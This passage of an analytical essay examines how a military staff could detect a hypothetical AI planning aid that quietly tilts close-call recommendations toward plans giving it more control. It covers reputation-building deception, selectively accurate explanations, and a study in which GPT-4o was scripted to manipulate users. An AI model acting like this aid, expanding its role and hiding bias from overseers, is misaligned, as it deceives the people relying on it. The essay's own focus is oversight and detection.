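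Officers would have a harder job than these participants, because the chatbots stated their reasons openly. A misaligned river aid is unlikely to disclose an aim of expanding its own role. It would probably write that a central pool gets shells to whichever brigade needs them most, which is a good reason. The staff could test whether that is the real reason. If the aid recommends the pool because shells are scarce, it should stop doing so when both brigades have plenty. But officers who accept the recommendation because they agree with it have little reason to run this test.

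People did become more careful when a chatbot would have more power. Participants declined to consult any of the three in 12% of cases, but refused to let any of them act on their behalf in 38%. Officers might likewise object to a proposal to put the aid in charge of the artillery. The river aid never proposes this, but gains control through a series of plans that each reach the staff as advice.

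### Why a good record need not show shared ends

An officer can also judge the aid by its history, but a year of being right about vehicles, fuel and roads may not mean it can be trusted on the river crossing. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows why, using models in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and can be judged only from behaviour.

In the basic case, the adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The friend tells the truth. The enemy also tells the truth while little is at stake, because a lie would gain little and destroy the listener's trust. When the stakes are high enough, the enemy exploits that trust by lying.

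Let q be the listener's estimate of the chance that the adviser is a friend, and t the chance that an enemy would tell the truth on the matter in hand. After one piece of true advice, the new estimate is:

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q)t)

If an enemy would always tell the truth on such matters, t is 1 and q′ equals q. A listener whose estimate starts at 90% will still be at 90% after a thousand correct vehicle labels. If an enemy would lie one time in ten, t is 0.9, and fifty true answers in a row raise the estimate from 90% to over 99.9%. So the length of the record matters less than whether an adviser with different aims would have behaved differently. For example, an aid whose aim was more control over supplies would gain nothing by mislabelling a truck as a tank.

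Sobel's enemy gives up a reputation for one profitable lie, but the river aid keeps its reputation because nobody counts its tilted rankings as errors. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a closer case, in which a false claim enters the sender's record only when someone detects it. In one example, a seller describes an item as being in excellent condition. The seller can manage its score while deceiving some buyers if they read that score as a rate of honesty. When buyers allow for undetected false claims, managing a reputation gains the seller nothing, and the best policy is to be either always honest or always deceptive. The corps could make the same allowance by treating a 95% accuracy score as covering only the advice that someone checked.

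It also helps to judge an aid's honesty and ability separately. *The Confidence Game* (2026) does this in a model where the two can vary separately in an adviser. A year of correct labels is good evidence of ability, but it is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest aid would have got some of them wrong. An officer who formed a single good impression of the aid would trust it on decisions that depend on honesty because it had shown ability. People can also make the opposite mistake, and suspect a hidden aim when a bad fuel forecast came from a weak model.

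Sobel's argument applies to an adviser that looks ahead. If the river aid had only picked up a bias from old exercises, it would not be waiting for a major decision to act on it, so its behaviour on minor matters would be a fairer sample of its behaviour on major ones of the same kind. In Sobel's model, even an enemy gives good advice as long as future trust is worth more to it than a betrayal today. Sobel uses this to explain long-term arrangements that have no binding contract. An aid due for replacement in three months would have less reason to keep giving good advice, because it has little future trust to protect.

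## Would safeguards against automation bias also catch a skewed aid?

If a good record and good reasons can't show that the river aid serves the corps's goals, the corps will have to rely on safeguards. Militaries and software designers already have several against automation bias, including training, explanations and on-screen warnings. Most are meant to get people to look at evidence that contradicts the machine.

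*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes contrary evidence part of the definition of automation bias. It calls the bias weak when people follow a machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and strong when they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. One of its examples is a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

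The river staff have no such instruments. By this definition, a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing contradicts it is not showing automation bias, and neither is a planner who accepts the pooled artillery. A safeguard could therefore eliminate automation bias without affecting the skew. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for two tools to make users reflect before accepting advice, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", but they test neither. In philosophy, a defeater is information that undermines the grounds for a belief. The useful defeater here would be the fact that the recommended plan gives the aid more to do, but a tool can display that only if someone has thought of it first.

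### Training

The West Point result suggests that training helps, but Kahn and colleagues had no untrained cadets to compare with the trained ones. People who choose a military academy, and get in, may be harder to sway even before training. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, therefore goes further than the study's design allows. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, was more careful in the article, saying that the result suggests such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

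The cadets knew more about AI than the 9,000 people surveyed in 2022. About 14% of the cadets answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the 2022 group. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so technical knowledge may not be the part of the cadets' education that mattered. An academy could find out by randomly assigning half a class to take an AI course a term early, then testing everyone before the other half takes it.

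General training in scepticism would probably change how readily officers accept advice more than how well they can tell a skewed ranking from a sound one. The cadets' habit of relying more on a well-tested adviser might even work against them, because the river aid would have passed its tests easily.

Training people to recognise a specific tactic has a better chance of catching a skewed aid. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that practice on weakened examples of manipulation helped people tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies, with 7,286 people, in which similar training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns static material such as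 social media posts. Still, much of the difficulty in seeing a pattern is knowing what to count, and an officer who had learned to ask which plan gives the software more to do would know what to count.

### Explanations

In the second Israeli experiment, participants saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to a commenter on Schneier's post. Shereshevsky reports that the extra detail removed the gap between the aid and human intelligence officers. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the aid's recommendations. That is an improvement if the aid is sound, since officers had been rejecting its advice because of its source.

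The same change could do harm if the aid is skewed. If explanations reassured officers enough that they accepted 90% of sound advice instead of 60%, their acceptance of skewed advice would rise from 52% to 86% in the earlier signal-detection example.

The river aid would also write its own explanations, and every sentence in them could be accurate. It might list the road reports, ammunition stocks and travel times without mentioning how much freedom the brigade commanders would lose. Another commenter on Schneier's post, who describes having worked with intelligence analysts, makes the related point that analysts can inspect the inputs they see but cannot tell whether the system has withheld others.

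Explanations have had mixed effects. Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, although people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Later results are less encouraging. Berger and colleagues' *Beyond AI advice* examined about 50,000 decisions across 16 experimental conditions in which an AI explained its answers, and found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. Dermatologists looking for skin cancer were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Explanations did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study either.

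Five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, suggest a reason. Explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the advice easier than doing the task from scratch. A fuel estimate that lists each truck's mileage meets that condition, because a clerk can add up the figures. An explanation of the river ranking does not, because checking it properly means producing new loss estimates. Explanations can therefore help officers notice poor advice that is easy to check, but the river aid gives sound advice when checking is easy.

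### Deciding before the advice arrives

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing because it interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed.

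The West Point cadets also identified each aircraft before receiving any advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured the cadets' error rate with that safeguard already in place, and officers who see the aid's ranking first might do worse.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure in which nobody has to weigh the AI's advice at all. A person and an AI each decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When everyone's errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is:

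accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

Here p is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI. Suppose analysts label vehicles correctly 75% of the time and an aid does so 80% of the time. A second analyst decides whenever the first disagrees with the aid. The first analyst and the aid are both right in 60% of cases. In another 11.25%, the aid is wrong and the second analyst correctly sides with the first. In 15%, the first analyst is wrong and the second correctly sides with the aid. Together, they label about 86% of vehicles correctly, which is better than the aid or an analyst alone. The second analyst is needed for 35% of vehicles, so each label takes 1.35 analysts on average. A majority vote among three analysts would be right 84% of the time and take about 2.4 analysts per label, even if the third voted only when the first two disagreed.

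In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues recombined answers that people had given without AI to estimate how the procedure would have done on ten datasets. They found that it would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice. This estimate doesn't show how a tie-breaker would behave knowing that a colleague and the AI had disagreed.

The whole gain came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, whereas people who directly received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Those people had already worked out the right answer, while a tie-breaker starts fresh on a case that may well be hard for everyone.

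The procedure could still help with the river aid's close calls, where there is no agreed right answer. Suppose planners working alone choose the self-serving plan half the time and the aid chooses it 60% of the time. The first planner and the aid both choose it in 30% of close calls. They disagree in 50%, and the tie-breaker chooses it in half of those, adding 25%. The corps therefore adopts the self-serving plan in 55% of close calls, which halves the skew without anyone noticing it. But if the aid always chose the self-serving plan, the corps would adopt it 75% of the time, because both planners would have to oppose the plan to block it.

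The benefit also depends on the planners' errors being independent of the aid's. If both planners have picked up the aid's preference, as people did in Vicente and Matute's experiments, they might each choose the self-serving plan 60% of the time. The procedure would then select it in about 65% of close calls, which is worse than letting the aid decide alone. Planners who take their loss estimates from the aid are not independent of it either, even if they have never seen its ranking.

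Berger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about accuracy. In their model, when people's decisions are highly correlated with the AI's, the procedure can't outperform both the AI and a three-person vote. In the paper's six datasets, it always beat the three-person vote but never the AI alone.

The choice of tie-breaker also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, the procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than ordinary advice when one of the less accurate people broke ties, and 6 to 17 points better when one of the most accurate did. The corps would want a tie-breaker who learned to plan river crossings without the aid.

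### Warnings during the conversation

Software can also monitor the adviser and alert the user. *AI Watchdog* describes an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI model classifies a message as manipulative. Its designers tested it with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with GPT-4o. For 10 of the chatbot's 28 messages, the researchers instructed it to manipulate the user in one of five ways: flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, introducing a topic nobody had raised, or encouraging something harmful. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, and the researchers also counted how often people chose the option the chatbot was promoting.

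| Safeguard (30 people in each group) | Scripted manipulations flagged | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulation, and the differences in flagging were not statistically significant. Yet the dismissible warning reduced compliance by 18 points, the only significant reduction. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the participants without a safeguard chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning. Making people write a reply, another form of cognitive forcing, had no detectable extra benefit. With only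 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, including a benefit from the briefings.

The warning tool also flagged many harmless messages. In the group with dismissible warnings, it gave about four false alarms per person and missed about 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations, so roughly a third of its alarms were false. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly neutral messages they checked, so few of these alarms can have caught real manipulation. The compliance figures cover only the choices that the chatbot was steering, so they cannot show whether the warnings also made people less likely to follow its sound suggestions.

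People who scored better on a test of susceptibility to misinformation flagged slightly more messages (a correlation of 0.19), but they followed the steer about as often as everyone else. This result was exploratory, but it gives reason to doubt that the officers who are best at spotting bad advice will also be the best at resisting it.

The classifier judged each exchange separately, using the researchers' definitions. It might catch an aid that described one river plan warmly in three sentences and the other flatly in one, because the researchers defined favouring a brand that way, but it could not catch a skew that appears only across many rankings. The corps could set up its own warning for whenever the aid ranked the self-serving plan first in a close call, but a fair aid would trigger it half the time. In 100 close calls, the skewed aid would trigger it 60 times, only about ten of them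 because of the skew.

### Checks that look for a pattern

Some checks compare many decisions instead of improving a single one. The case for using them at a headquarters rests on reasoning and the calculated figures below, not on measurements.

The easiest option is to log which way people and the aid disagree. If planners already decide first, a clerk needs to record only the two choices and which plan would give the aid more to do. Suppose the planners and the aid disagree in 20% of close calls, and the aid picks the self-serving plan in three-quarters of those disagreements. The aid then chooses the self-serving plan ten percentage points more often than the planners do, which is the same skew as before. Twenty-three disagreements, from about 115 close calls, would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The earlier comparison needed 305 close calls from the aid and 305 from the planners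 because they ranked different cases. When both rank the same cases, the ones on which they agree drop out of the comparison.

A log of overruled recommendations would understate the aid's skew, because planners who see the aid's ranking before they decide will already have adopted part of that skew.

The corps could also use Arcuschin and colleagues' method of matched cases. The aid would rank two versions of the same central plan, one in which it runs the ammunition pool itself and one in which a human logistics cell does. Both versions should state the same expected speed and accuracy, so that they differ only in whether they serve the aid's suspected interest. A third version could have another company's software run the pool, to test whether the aid favours itself or automation in general.

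Suppose the aid's ranking changes in 60 of 1,000 such pairs, and in 45 of those 60 the central plan ranks higher when the aid runs the pool. A fair aid would produce a split at least that uneven in its own favour in only about one in 10,000 tests of this size. The staff should mix the pairs in with ordinary requests so that the aid is less likely to recognise the test.

The corps could also run a second aid and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. If the second aid is fair and chooses independently, the two will disagree in about half of the close calls, and the river aid will be on the self-serving side in 60% of those. But if both aids learned the same skew from the same exercises, their disagreements will split evenly and the corps will be wrongly reassured. The second aid therefore needs different developers and different training data, not just a different brand name.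 Older planning software with fixed rules might be a better choice than another language model because, although it may plan less well, it is less likely to be wrong in the same direction.

These comparisons can also narrow down the cause a little. If a second aid shows no skew and differs from the first mainly in its training exercises, those exercises become the most likely cause of the first aid's skew.

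### What suspicion costs

All of these checks take time. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed in *Beyond AI advice*, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. At the Iran war's pace of about 340 targets a day, those rates would add roughly 75 to 165 decisions daily, and a first person would also have to judge every target without the aid.

Officers who become suspicious of an AI also reject good advice. In those datasets, the AI correctly disagreed with people's own judgement in 21% of all cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. People took the correct advice about a third of the time and the wrong advice a fifth of the time. In every 100 decisions, they gained about seven correct answers by following the AI and lost two or three, and they missed another 14 by rejecting its advice. If they had learned to ignore the AI altogether, they would have given up seven correct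 answers to save two or three.

Blanket suspicion is a much worse trade-off when the aid is slightly skewed. Suppose 2,000 recommendations include 100 close calls, and the skew changes the aid's choice in ten of those. If officers become suspicious enough to accept only 60% of sound advice instead of 90%, the signal-detection example implies that they will reject three or four more of the ten skewed recommendations, along with about 600 more sound ones. Many of those 600 refusals will do little harm, but some could be as harmful as the Vincennes crew's failure to heed a correct identification.

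Suspicion costs far less if officers confine it to close calls, which the corps could leave to planners, with or without a tie-breaker.
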